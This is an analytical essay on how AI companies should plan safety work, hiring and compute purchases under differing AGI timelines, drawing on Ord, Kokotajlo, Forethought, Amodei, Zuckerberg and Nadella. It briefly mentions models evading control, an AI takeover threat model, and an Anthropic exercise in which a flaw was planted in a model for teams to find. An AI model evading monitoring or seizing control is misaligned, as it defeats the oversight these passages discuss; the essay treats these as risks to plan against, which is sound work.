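Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If AGI comes in 2028, a company will have to rely on roughly the tests it has now. They would be crude but still very valuable, because a company that doesn't know what its model can do won't know which safeguards to apply. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that case-by-case audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, fall far short of systematic assessment.

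Today's tests would be obsolete by 2040, since models would probably have passed them many years earlier, but experienced testers, trusted testing organisations and a long record of results would still be useful. Evaluations can also help settle the disagreement about timelines. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers look for ways to gather evidence faster where experts disagree about a risk, such as loss of control. A company that measures its models in the same way every few months gets some of that evidence with little effort.

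Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. In 2028 a thief might get AGI or something close to it, so good security would be very valuable. Brundage (2025) considers weights a good target for protection even though preventing theft is hard. Keeping out a determined government is harder still. A talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, suggests that companies whose AI can automate AI research may need security at that level, or strong arguments that they can control the model, and that this might not be technically possible yet.

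The weights that a company protects in 2027 will be worth little in 2040. OpenAI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about 60 cents in two years, and a thief could soon buy the same ability legally. But a secure way of working, with carefully chosen staff and data centres designed to resist theft, would last until 2040. Companies are building the data centres now and would find it expensive to rebuild them, so someone with long timelines has a good reason to pay for secure designs early.

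Incident response means deciding in advance who will shut a model down, whom the company will tell and how it will investigate. A small team can write and rehearse such a plan within months. If AGI arrives in 2028, the plan might be one of the few new safeguards that a company could finish in time. If AGI arrives in 2040, the company would still need the plan for ordinary accidents and attacks before then, but would have to keep rehearsing it as staff left and systems changed. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that proper incident reporting could show when current safety methods start to fail. The post says companies neglect such easy measures because they have little interest in adopting them, citing the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who has a list of 40 fairly easy things that companies are not doing. If that is right, many companies would lack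 basic safeguards even if everyone agreed about timelines.

Monitoring deployed systems means checking what models and their users do after release. Kapoor and Kokotajlo would probably differ most about its value in 2028. Monitoring can catch misuse and odd behaviour in the models that lead up to AGI, and it would give warning if those models started to evade control. But according to Asterisk, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. On their view, monitoring gives companies some extra time to solve alignment. On Kapoor and Narayanan's view, companies would still rely heavily on monitoring in 2040, and spending on it now would give them more than a decade of practice. Monitoring would also cost more as people used AI more.

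All four preparations are worth making on either timeline, but the reasons for making them, and the parts worth doing, often differ.

### The same list with different budgets

People with different timelines can agree on everything a company should do and still disagree about what it should do first. Suppose a company can fund either a one-year safety project or a five-year research programme, and each is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives. Ord's distribution gives the one-year project roughly a 97 per cent chance of finishing in time and the five-year programme about 80 per cent, so the programme should come first if it would do more than 1.2 times as much good for the same money. On Kokotajlo's figures, the chances are about 90 per cent and less than 50 per cent, so the programme would have to do at least 1.8 times as much good. If the true figure is 1.5, the programme should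 come first on Ord's distribution, but the project should come first on Kokotajlo's.

Kapoor and Kokotajlo would each have listed both items. A joint list would also hide the disagreement about alignment shown in the table, since Kapoor would want to spend more on other controls and Kokotajlo more on alignment research.

People who share the same fears still disagree about how to divide their effort. In the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi complains that those working to prevent a catastrophe put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. The reader of Ord's essay who wanted most people to concentrate on short timelines takes the opposite view. Both could still accept everything on Brundage's list.

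Brundage was right that a company can begin much of the work without settling when AGI will arrive. His argument is less useful for setting budgets, because the same researchers cannot build a monitoring system and found a new field at the same time. A board that wants to know whether its members really agree could ask each of them to divide 100 safety staff among the items on the list and name the one they would cut first.

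## When does a different date call for a different plan?

A company cannot choose when AGI arrives, so it has to judge a plan by averaging over the possible dates. For each date, it multiplies the probability that AGI arrives then by what the plan would be worth in that case, and adds up the results:

value of a plan = Σ (probability of date t × value of the plan if AGI arrives at t)

The company should choose the plan with the highest total. Two leaders with different timelines will get different totals, but they will disagree about what to do only if a different plan has the highest total for each of them.

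Suppose a safety team can take on either a quick project or a slow one. The quick project is worth 1.5 if AGI comes early and 0.5 if it comes late, because by then the models it was designed for will be obsolete. The slow project is worth nothing if AGI comes before it finishes and 2 if AGI comes late. If p is the probability that AGI comes early, the expected value of the quick project is 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + p, and that of the slow project is 2(1 − p), or 2 − 2p. The two are equal when p is 0.5, and the quick project is better when p is higher.

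| Probability of early AGI | Quick project | Slow project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.6 | 1.8 | Slow |
| 40 per cent | 0.9 | 1.2 | Slow |
| 60 per cent | 1.1 | 0.8 | Quick |

Leaders at 10 and 40 per cent make the same choice, while leaders at 40 and 60 per cent choose differently, despite being closer together, because they are on opposite sides of the threshold. A small error that crosses the threshold does little harm, though. Someone at 51 per cent who should be at 49 picks the wrong project but loses only 0.03, while someone at 60 per cent who should be at 10 loses 1.2. A board should therefore work hard on its forecast when the probabilities it finds plausible lie well to both sides of the threshold, and otherwise proceed with the project.

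The threshold depends on how much each project is worth. If the slow project were worth 5 instead of 2, it would be the better choice unless the chance of early AGI were above 75 per cent. Ord uses this reasoning in his essay for Forethought. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, allowing for AI timelines will leave it the best about half the time, since the best option is often several times better than the next. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and on his forecast that delay leaves it with 80 per cent of its expected value.

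Whether an AGI date is "early" depends on how long the project takes. Kokotajlo and Ord would both choose the slow project if it took until the start of 2029, but only Ord would choose it if it took five years.

In April 2025, two of Google DeepMind's founders had different forecasts for AGI, but both forecasts were probably compatible with the same safety plan. Fortune (2025) reported that Legg's median date was 2028, while Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Legg co-authored, assumes only that powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. Hassabis could accept that assumption too, because his range began in 2030, so the company could adopt the plan without deciding which founder was right.

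### Dividing the work

A team can usually divide its people among several projects, and the first ten researchers on a problem tend to achieve more than the next ten. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) examined what this means for AI safety, assuming that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work they put in. Each doubling of the work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of one more researcher is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline.

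Suppose a company is splitting 100 safety researchers between work that helps only if AGI comes early and work that helps only if it comes late. If success matters equally in both cases and nobody else is working on either problem, the company should maximise p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(100 − x), where p is the probability that AGI comes early and x is the number of researchers on early work. The maximum is at x = 100p, so leaders who put the chance of early AGI at 10, 40 and 60 per cent would assign 10, 40 and 60 researchers to early work. The leaders at 10 and 40 per cent, who agreed before, now differ by 30 researchers. The leaders at 40 and 60 per cent differ by only 20, when before they disagreed about the whole team.

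The best plan can depend heavily on how much work other people will do. If AGI comes late, others will have many more years to work on the problem. Suppose the chance of early AGI is 20 per cent, and outsiders will contribute the equivalent of 100 researchers to the early problem and 900 to the late one. Suppose also that the value of adding a researcher to either problem is proportional to the chance of that scenario divided by the number of researchers working on it. The company should then put all 100 of its researchers on the early problem, although it thinks late AGI is four times as likely. Even the hundredth researcher does slightly more good there, since 0.2/200 is more than 0.8/900.

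Cotton-Barratt tried to quantify this. He called AI "soon" if it came within twenty years and "later" if it came in the fifty years after that, and asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median guess was that AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later. They thought work on the early problem was 1.5 times as well aimed, because people can see near problems more clearly, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by their estimates an extra unit of work aimed at AI soon was worth about three times as much as one aimed at AI later.

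A second model reversed the result, making work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable. In this model, work done today attracts more people to the same problem in future, so the later problem benefits from more years of growth. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and saw a weak case for giving early AI more attention. His colleagues' guesses also varied widely. In the first model, using the lowest guess for every factor gives a ratio of about 0.1, and using the highest gives about 150. These figures are too uncertain for a company to set a budget with, but they show that what others will do can matter as much as the date. He also counted dates until 2035 as "soon", including many that people now call medium.

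### Hedging and betting

Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. Someone who hedges gives short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI comes soon. Someone who bets on early AI works as if it will come soon. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on.

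We can't tell whether a company is betting on a date or filling a gap by looking at its choices alone. The company that put all 100 of its researchers on the early problem seems to be betting on early AGI, but it is filling a gap if everyone else's work brings the totals to 200 researchers on the early problem and 900 on the late one. The early problem's share is then close to the 20 per cent chance of early AGI. But if every company follows the same reasoning, there may never be 900 researchers on the late problem. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* recommends a mixture of time horizons for the whole community working on a risk, which leaves open what any one member should do.

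*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a model published on the forum LessWrong, avoids this difficulty by assuming that a single funder controls all the money the community has set aside for AI risk. The funder decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind each control only part of the relevant money and staff, and each may respond to what the other does. Before either company moves people from one problem to another, it should at least find out what its rivals' safety teams are working on. This would take far less effort than making a better forecast.

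### Does effort do more good if AGI comes early?

Leverage is how much good an effort would do if AGI arrived at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. Cotton-Barratt's argument about neglected problems is one reason to expect more leverage at early dates. The reader of Ord's essay who favoured short timelines added that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late date often helps little if AGI comes early. If this raised the quick project's value under late AGI from 0.5 to 1, the threshold would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. Leverage was only part of this reader's case, because they also thought there was an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years.

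Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) challenges this view. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

| By the end of | Who would probably lead | What else would be different |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading American companies | Little use of AI by governments or outside software, no binding international agreements, and a fast takeoff |
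| 2035 | Probably an American company or government project, perhaps a new one, with a substantial chance of China | AI at today's level would have had years to spread, and takeoff would probably be slower |
| 2045 | The United States or China, with about equal odds | AI would be deeply embedded in the economy, and the safety field would have had two more decades to learn |

People who argue for planning around short timelines usually focus on when work can most reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows. It estimates that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AGI arrived in 2035 than if it arrived in 2027. A few people would be more likely to seize extreme power if it arrived in 2027. Forethought also estimates that the future would be 55 to 90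 per cent more valuable with AGI in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence by 2045.

On this basis, if someone could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AGI arrives in 2035, the 2027 case would have more leverage only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.5 points in that case. Their decision should also depend on how likely they think each date is. If they think 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, work aimed at 2027 would have to cut the risk by about 3 points for every point they could cut by aiming at 2035.

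Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass the test, so they should focus on the early part of a two-to-ten-year range. Funders should focus on the later part. If AGI is close, skilled people will be scarcer than money, since nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before new projects have found staff. With more time, projects can grow, and funders might eventually be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour. Some work aims to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as making coups less likely. For that work, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on dates more than ten years away, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AGI arrives then.

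A frontier company has both staff and money, so it could follow both pieces of advice. Its researchers, who know the current models well, could concentrate on the next few years. Meanwhile, the company could set aside part of its safety budget for projects that cannot yet use the money. It would need to protect that money, since a chief executive short of compute would be tempted to spend it.

Forethought calls the publication a rough research note, and its appendix shows how rough the numbers are. Mia and Will, who made the estimates, each multiplied four probabilities: the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to enough people with good values, and then avoiding failures in how people reflect on their values or reconcile them. Each product is a rough score for the value of a future without AI takeover.

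| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | 2035 score divided by 2027 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 1.54 |

Mia's score for 2027 is almost five times Will's. Most of this gap comes from the third probability, which Mia puts at 57 per cent and Will at 16. The test uses only the last column, where their figures are much closer. Mia's score for 2045 may be an error, since her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, but correcting it would not change the order of the three dates.

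Mia describes three of her four inputs as "illegible guesses", and Will was particularly unsure of one of his. They say they could easily have found the 2027 future the most valuable with a slightly different model or on a different day. So a company should not treat 1.5 as a real threshold, but it should still ask, as they do, what its success would lead to. If Anthropic's safety work prevented a takeover in 2027 but left a handful of people in control of the most powerful AI, it would have achieved less than the fall in takeover risk suggests.

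### Basic research or work on current models

In April 2025, the prospect of AGI arriving soon influenced what Anthropic researched. Amodei (2025) wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he would bet strongly on research into what happens inside AI models producing a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years. He compared this method to an MRI scan. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the method might come three to nine years too late.

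Amodei took this as a reason to work harder on interpretability rather than move researchers elsewhere. Anthropic was "doubling down", he wrote, and aimed to have interpretability reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He argued that every advance makes it a little easier to find faults. An unfinished scan is therefore still useful, unlike the slow project when AGI comes early. In one experiment, Anthropic had a team plant a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

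He also expected that more effort would bring the scan forward, and urged other companies and academics to join in. Whether more effort can speed up research depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a programme would take 50 researchers eight years and AGI is four years away. If they can do all the work in parallel, the company could finish in time by hiring 50 more. If the work has eight stages of a year each, and every stage needs the results of the one before, the extra 50 will hardly help.

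Some research has stages that must be done in order. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Serial depth is a reason to start such research early, though Ord was less certain of this than of anything else in his essay. The examples he knew from business suggested that people needed to start only a couple of years ahead.

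Amodei's history of interpretability suggests that the field needs more than that. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found individual neurons in vision models that responded to things like cars or wheels. When Anthropic looked for similar neurons in language models in 2021, it found that most neurons mixed many unrelated concepts. This held up the work until researchers found that a technique from signal processing could separate the concepts. They then identified more than 30 million of the perhaps billion or more concepts in one medium-sized model, and began tracing how concepts combine into steps of reasoning. More staff might have found the technique sooner, but nobody could have traced those steps before separating the concepts.

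Basic research that has many stages needs an early start more than a large team. A company that is unsure of the date could keep a small group on each line of such research and put most of its people on work that more people would speed up. If AGI comes in 2028, the company will have lost a few salaries, but if it comes in 2038, each group will have had ten more years than one founded at the last minute.

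Ord's other arguments can lead to the opposite advice when the date is nearer. In 2014, the median expert in a survey he cited put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040. He thought that with so long to go, research on a specific danger could easily address the wrong danger or duplicate what others would do anyway, and might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He recommended first recruiting people, building skills and working out which direction to take. Companies can now study dangerous behaviour in models close to the ones they worry about, so research done early loses much less of its value. Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's point that some direct work is worth doing early in case the risk comes sooner than expected.

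### Hiring

The published reply to Brundage, written a few years ago, argued that the right actions change if people's timelines differ by more than a couple of years. For AGI before 2030, the reply recommended winning over senior researchers and highly motivated young people who could contribute within a few years. It gave 90 per cent confidence that general community building would be more promising if AGI comes later, because students recruited today may take many years to do their best work, and some will recruit others. Similarly, a company that expects AGI in 2028 would pay a great deal for an experienced security engineer and cut its graduate scheme, while one that expects it in 2040 would protect the scheme.

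The reply also argued that short timelines justify taking more risks on people. If a vital organisation has good but not ideal founders, a funder who expects AGI after 2030 should probably wait a couple of years for better ones, while a funder who expects it sooner probably should not. A company hiring a head of security faces the same choice. Suppose one candidate can start now and would do the job 70 per cent as well as an ideal candidate who can start in two years. If AGI is T years away, the first would do the equivalent of 0.7T years of the ideal candidate's work by then, and the ideal candidate would do T − 2. The company should therefore hire the first if T is less than about 6.7. But if it could replace them with the ideal candidate in two years, it should hire them now whenever it expects AGI.

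One commenter objected that the reply treats timelines as single dates. The commenter argued that if the distribution is broad, moving the median by two years shifts the probability of AGI by any given year only a few percentage points. The commenter thought it better to ask which strategies would help if AGI arrives in 2030, and was especially worried about risky plans that look good only to someone far too confident about the date.

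The objection is right about risky plans but understates the effect of a two-year shift. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 35 per cent chance that AGI arrives between January 2029 and January 2033, or nearly nine percentage points a year. Moving the distribution by two years would change the chance of AGI by a given date in that period by about seventeen points, enough to raise a leader's estimate from 40 per cent to well over half. With Ord's broader distribution, the change would be about nine points. A company near a threshold could reasonably change its plan under Kokotajlo's distribution, and often under Ord's.

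The reply agreed that large funders should plan over the full distribution, but argued that this was too much to ask of individuals, who should aim to have solved their part of the problem by a particular year. A company can do both. For example, its board could assign 60 of its 100 safety researchers to prepare for AGI by 2029 and 40 to prepare for AGI in the late 2030s, so that each team works to one date. If its forecast changes, the board can move ten people between the teams without asking everyone to start again.

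### Plans that assume today's competitors

Many plans depend on who will be building AGI. The reply to Brundage gave an 85 per cent chance that AGI, if it arrived before 2030, would come from an organisation already trying to build it, and counted fewer than fifteen serious candidates. It therefore favoured working with companies directly if AGI was close. If AGI was further off, it expected many more companies to join the race, along with governments, and gave China a better chance of leading. An agreement among five American companies to share information about dangerous behaviour could be very valuable in 2028, but by 2035 it might leave out whoever was ahead. A company with longer timelines should therefore write the agreement so that newcomers, including foreign ones, can join.

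A company might also no longer be at the frontier by the time AGI arrives. Ord thinks a burst bubble could remove some of the companies that moved first and spent too much. Suppose a company has a 90 per cent chance of still being a leader in 2028 and a 40 per cent chance in 2035. A safeguard that works only with its own software loses more than half its expected value between those dates, while a method that any developer can use keeps much more. Longer timelines are therefore a reason to publish safety research and tools, even for a company that would rather keep them for a competitive advantage.

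The date can even decide whether a policy helps or harms. In his interpretability essay, Amodei supported controls on exporting chips to China partly because they could give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead. Those countries could then use some of that time to make interpretability work before they built the most powerful AI. This argument makes most sense if AGI arrives while the controls still hold China back. Ord warns that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response, and might have pulled ahead because of the controls. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines. Amodei regards the controls as a good idea in their own right, but if Ord is right, a company that lobbies for them is relying on AGI to arrive before China catches up.

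## How much computing capacity should a company buy before it knows the date?

Getting the date wrong does a frontier company the most harm when it buys compute, because it has to order a year or two ahead and pay whether or not there is enough demand. Anthropic cannot cancel a large part of its orders, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). A company also cannot save unused capacity for later. Equipment that loses its value within five or six years makes up three-quarters of the cost of a data centre, according to a figure Patel put to Microsoft's chief executive in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. A company that buys chips for AGI in 2028 will have to replace them if AGI arrives in 2034.

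### Amodei's case for buying less

In a calculation he gave Patel in February 2026, Amodei started with Anthropic earning revenue at a rate of about $10 billion a year. If that rate kept growing tenfold annually, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Expecting that growth, Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to start at the end of 2027. Amodei counted this as $5 trillion because the company would be paying for five years. But if revenue came to $800 billion instead, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save Anthropic from bankruptcy.

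In by far the mildest of Amodei's three cases, the company has revenue of $800 billion, eighty times what Anthropic was earning, and still fails. It has promised its suppliers everything it expected to earn, so it is $200 billion a year short before paying any staff.

| Growth after early 2026 | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, as planned | $1,000 billion | None |
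| Slightly below plan | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Even if revenue in the last case then climbed smoothly to $1 trillion during 2028, Anthropic would take in only about $390 billion that year. A forecast that was right except for being a year early would cost it more than $600 billion.

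Amodei was more uncertain about the diffusion lag than about the technology. In his example, even if AI invented a cure for every disease, someone would still have to test the drugs, manufacture them and get them approved, and pharmaceutical companies would keep some of the money. COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and people are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the vaccine was developed.

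Uncertainty about the lag between the technology and the revenue adds to any uncertainty about when the technology will arrive. Suppose a leader is certain that the country of geniuses will arrive in 2027, 2028 or 2029, and that the large revenue will follow one or two years later, with equal odds in each case. The revenue could then arrive in any year from 2028 to 2031, and no single year has more than a one in three chance. Even with such short timelines, this leader is far too uncertain to place an order that would bankrupt the company if the forecast were off by a year.

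Amodei therefore bought enough computing capacity for revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. He thought Anthropic had some protection against buying too much because it sells mainly to businesses, which are less fickle than consumers, and earns better margins. He suspected that some of his competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet".

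### Patel's objection

Patel doubted that a shortage of customers would matter much. If JPMorgan or Moderna did not want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on making better AI. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run them. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than $300 billion, since AI models improve only with the logarithm of the compute used. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion of compute. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but said a company had to weigh it against the chance of going bankrupt first.

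Putting the geniuses to work on AI has another weakness. Their research may give the company a better model next year, but it brings in no cash this year to pay suppliers.

Patel still thought that such caution suited someone who expected to wait about ten years for AI to earn trillions. Amodei replied that he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later.

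He also thought the industry as a whole was building roughly what Patel wanted. He estimated it would add data centres drawing 10 to 15 gigawatts of electricity in 2026 and triple that rate each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost several trillion dollars a year. However, many companies would share the cost, and some could go bankrupt without stopping the others.

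Amodei's reply shows that his forecast differs from that of someone who expects to wait ten years, but not that such a person would buy a different amount of compute in his position.

### Zuckerberg's case for buying early

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks buying too late is a bigger risk than buying too early. He told the journalist Alex Heath in a podcast interview published on 18 September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate (Zuckerberg and Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). But if a company builds for superintelligence in five years and it becomes possible in three, he said, the company will be "out of position" for what he expects to be the most important technology in history (Smith 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*).

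Zuckerberg gave investors the full argument on 29 October, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more, and he wanted to build for the most optimistic of these dates. Meta would then be ideally placed if superintelligence came early. Otherwise, it would use the spare compute to choose better posts and advertisements for the 3.5 billion people who use its apps every day. In the worst case, he said, Meta would build more slowly until it needed all the capacity it already had.

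When an analyst asked about the cost, Zuckerberg added that Meta could sell spare capacity, since outside companies were asking for it almost every week. He conceded that building a couple of years too early would mean "some loss and depreciation".

Meta could afford such a loss much more easily than Anthropic. Its operating profit was $20.5 billion that quarter, so $200 billion was a little under ten quarters' profit. A few months later, the same sum would have been twenty years' revenue for Anthropic at its rate then. Meta could also use spare compute immediately. One new advertising model, which used more compute and data than its predecessors, had raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) by over 2 per cent in tests on Instagram.

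The plan depends on how much compute the advertising business can use profitably. As evidence, Zuckerberg said that Meta had repeatedly built what it considered an aggressive amount and then wanted more. But Meta was spending only $70 to $72 billion on capital investment in 2025. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that it planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026. The best uses of extra compute presumably come first, so doubling the budget will eventually fund uses that do not pay for themselves.

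Meta's ability to absorb losses has limits, too. In the third quarter of 2025 its operations brought in about $30 billion in cash before capital investment, an annual rate of about $120 billion, which is less than a budget of $135 billion. Revenue growth of 26 per cent a year would probably close the gap, but a company that invests all its cash has little left to cover a mistake.

In the interview with Heath, Zuckerberg called an AI bubble "quite possible". According to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he said the companies that built railways and fibre-optic networks were right about the value of what they built, but many borrowed too much and went out of business after a few years of weak demand. Others then bought their assets cheaply. This supports Amodei's caution as well as Meta's confidence, because a company has to survive the bad years to buy assets cheaply.

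Meta has also found a cheaper way to prepare for an early date. Susan Li, its finance chief, told investors that the company was preparing data-centre sites in advance so that it could add capacity quickly when needed. If equipment is three-quarters of the cost, an empty site costs at most about a quarter as much as a full one. Meta can do the slow work of securing land and power now and buy the chips later, when it knows more.

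### Microsoft's caution and OpenAI's new suppliers

Microsoft can also bear large losses, yet in the second half of 2024 it gave up some sites it had planned to lease. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. By November 2025, when he and Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella, he had cut that forecast to about 9.5 gigawatts.

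Nadella gave several reasons for the pause that had little to do with the date of AGI. Nvidia was releasing new chips faster, and each generation needed different power and cooling, so a building designed for one might not suit the next. He did not want to "get stuck" with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation. He also needed capacity in Europe, India and elsewhere, partly because some governments restrict where data can go.

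Suppose a company has $100 billion to spend on chips, and chips that do twice as much work per dollar will come out in two years. If it spends everything now, it gets 100 units of capacity. If it spends half now and half in two years, it ends up with 150 units but has only 50 until then. Waiting is a bad idea only if the company badly needs the other 50 sooner, for example because AGI arrives. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that should probably wait, while someone who thinks the chance is 60 per cent might buy everything now.

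Dwarkesh Patel asked Satya Nadella what Microsoft should do if it did not expect until 2040 what Sam Altman expected in three years. Nadella said he would treat research compute as a research and development expense and increase it perhaps tenfold every 16 months or two years. Other compute should follow demand. A company may build ahead of its customers, he said, but its demand plan must not go "completely off kilter". Under this rule, the expected date of AGI influences the research budget much more than the larger sums spent on serving customers.

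OpenAI's plans changed in the opposite direction. Microsoft had been increasing the capacity for training OpenAI's models about tenfold every 18 months, but Nadella did not want Microsoft to become "a hoster for one company". OpenAI wanted more freedom to buy compute elsewhere. Under a 2025 agreement between them, OpenAI can run ChatGPT on anyone's servers, while its API for developers stays on Microsoft's, with a few exceptions.

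At Amodei's prices, the thirty-odd gigawatts that OpenAI announced that year would cost $300 to $450 billion a year once they were all running. Dwarkesh Patel told Nadella that AI labs were projecting revenue of $100 billion in 2027–28. OpenAI could therefore carry out its plans only if its revenue kept growing very quickly after that, or if it spread construction over many years. Nadella said of revenue forecasts that an independent lab has to "put some numbers out there" to raise money. Announcements of capacity can also help a lab raise money, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe than an order the company cannot cancel.

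### A worked purchase

A simplified example helps to separate what a company believes from what it can afford. Suppose a company must decide now how much capacity to have for one future year, and each dollar of capacity can serve up to two dollars of revenue. (Amodei's own toy model had $100 billion of compute, half of it for training, supporting $150 billion of revenue.) The company's profit is then

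profit = the smaller of (demand) and (2 × capacity) − capacity

Demand may turn out to be $200, $600 or $2,000 billion. A leader who expects large revenue soon gives these outcomes chances of 15, 25 and 60 per cent. A leader who expects it later gives them chances of 40, 50 and 10 per cent. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Capacity bought | Profit if demand is 200 | Profit if demand is 600 | Profit if demand is 2,000 | Expected profit, if large revenue is likely soon | Expected profit, if it is likely later |
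|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | −100 | 300 | 300 | 240 | 140 |
| 1,000 | −800 | −400 | 1,000 | 380 | −420 |

A company that could survive any loss should buy $1,000 billion of capacity on the optimistic forecast and $300 billion on the other forecast. Buying $1,000 billion instead of $300 billion raises profit by $700 billion if demand is $2,000 billion and lowers it by $700 billion otherwise. Such a company therefore needs to know only whether demand of $2,000 billion is more likely than not.

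Suppose that a loss of $150 billion would destroy the company. It cannot buy $1,000 billion of capacity, because even the optimistic leader sees a 40 per cent chance of losing at least $400 billion. Neither of the other two purchases risks a loss that would destroy the company, and the $300 billion purchase has the higher expected profit on either forecast. The two leaders should therefore place the same order, even though one gives the highest demand a 60 per cent chance and the other gives it 10 per cent.

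A company's ability to absorb losses can therefore matter more than the date. Patel was right that Amodei's purchases looked like those of someone with longer timelines, but this isn't evidence that Amodei doubted his own forecast, because a company that cannot afford to act fully on short timelines will often buy the same amount as a more sceptical company.

Zuckerberg argues that spare capacity can be put to another use. Suppose each dollar of idle capacity earns back 80 cents, say by improving advertisements. The largest possible loss on the $1,000 billion purchase then falls from $800 billion to $80 billion, which the weaker company could survive. The optimistic leader should now buy $1,000 billion, for an expected profit of $628 billion. The other leader should still buy $300 billion, for an expected profit of $204 billion, compared with $148 billion for the largest purchase. Because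 the fallback protects the company from ruin, the best purchase again depends on the leader's forecast.

If a company could recover more than about 89 cents on the dollar from idle capacity, even the leader who expects AGI later should buy the largest amount. Zuckerberg's claim that Meta should build early regardless of when AGI arrives requires a recovery rate close to that. Meta may well recover that much on its next few billion dollars of compute, but it is much less likely to do so on the next few hundred billion.

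Companies can also sell shares so that they can survive a larger loss, or negotiate contracts that make the loss smaller. According to InterCapital's summary for investors, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic's revenue collapsed, it could give notice and would owe roughly another $3.75 billion. But SpaceX could withdraw the capacity just as quickly.

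The example leaves out competitors and the possibility that building capacity brings AGI closer. It also includes only one purchase decision, whereas a company orders more every few months and can learn from the demand it sees.

### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than the tenfold annual rate that Amodei had used for planning, although he had guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat during the year. Its annualised revenue was about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought it to about $68 billion by then.

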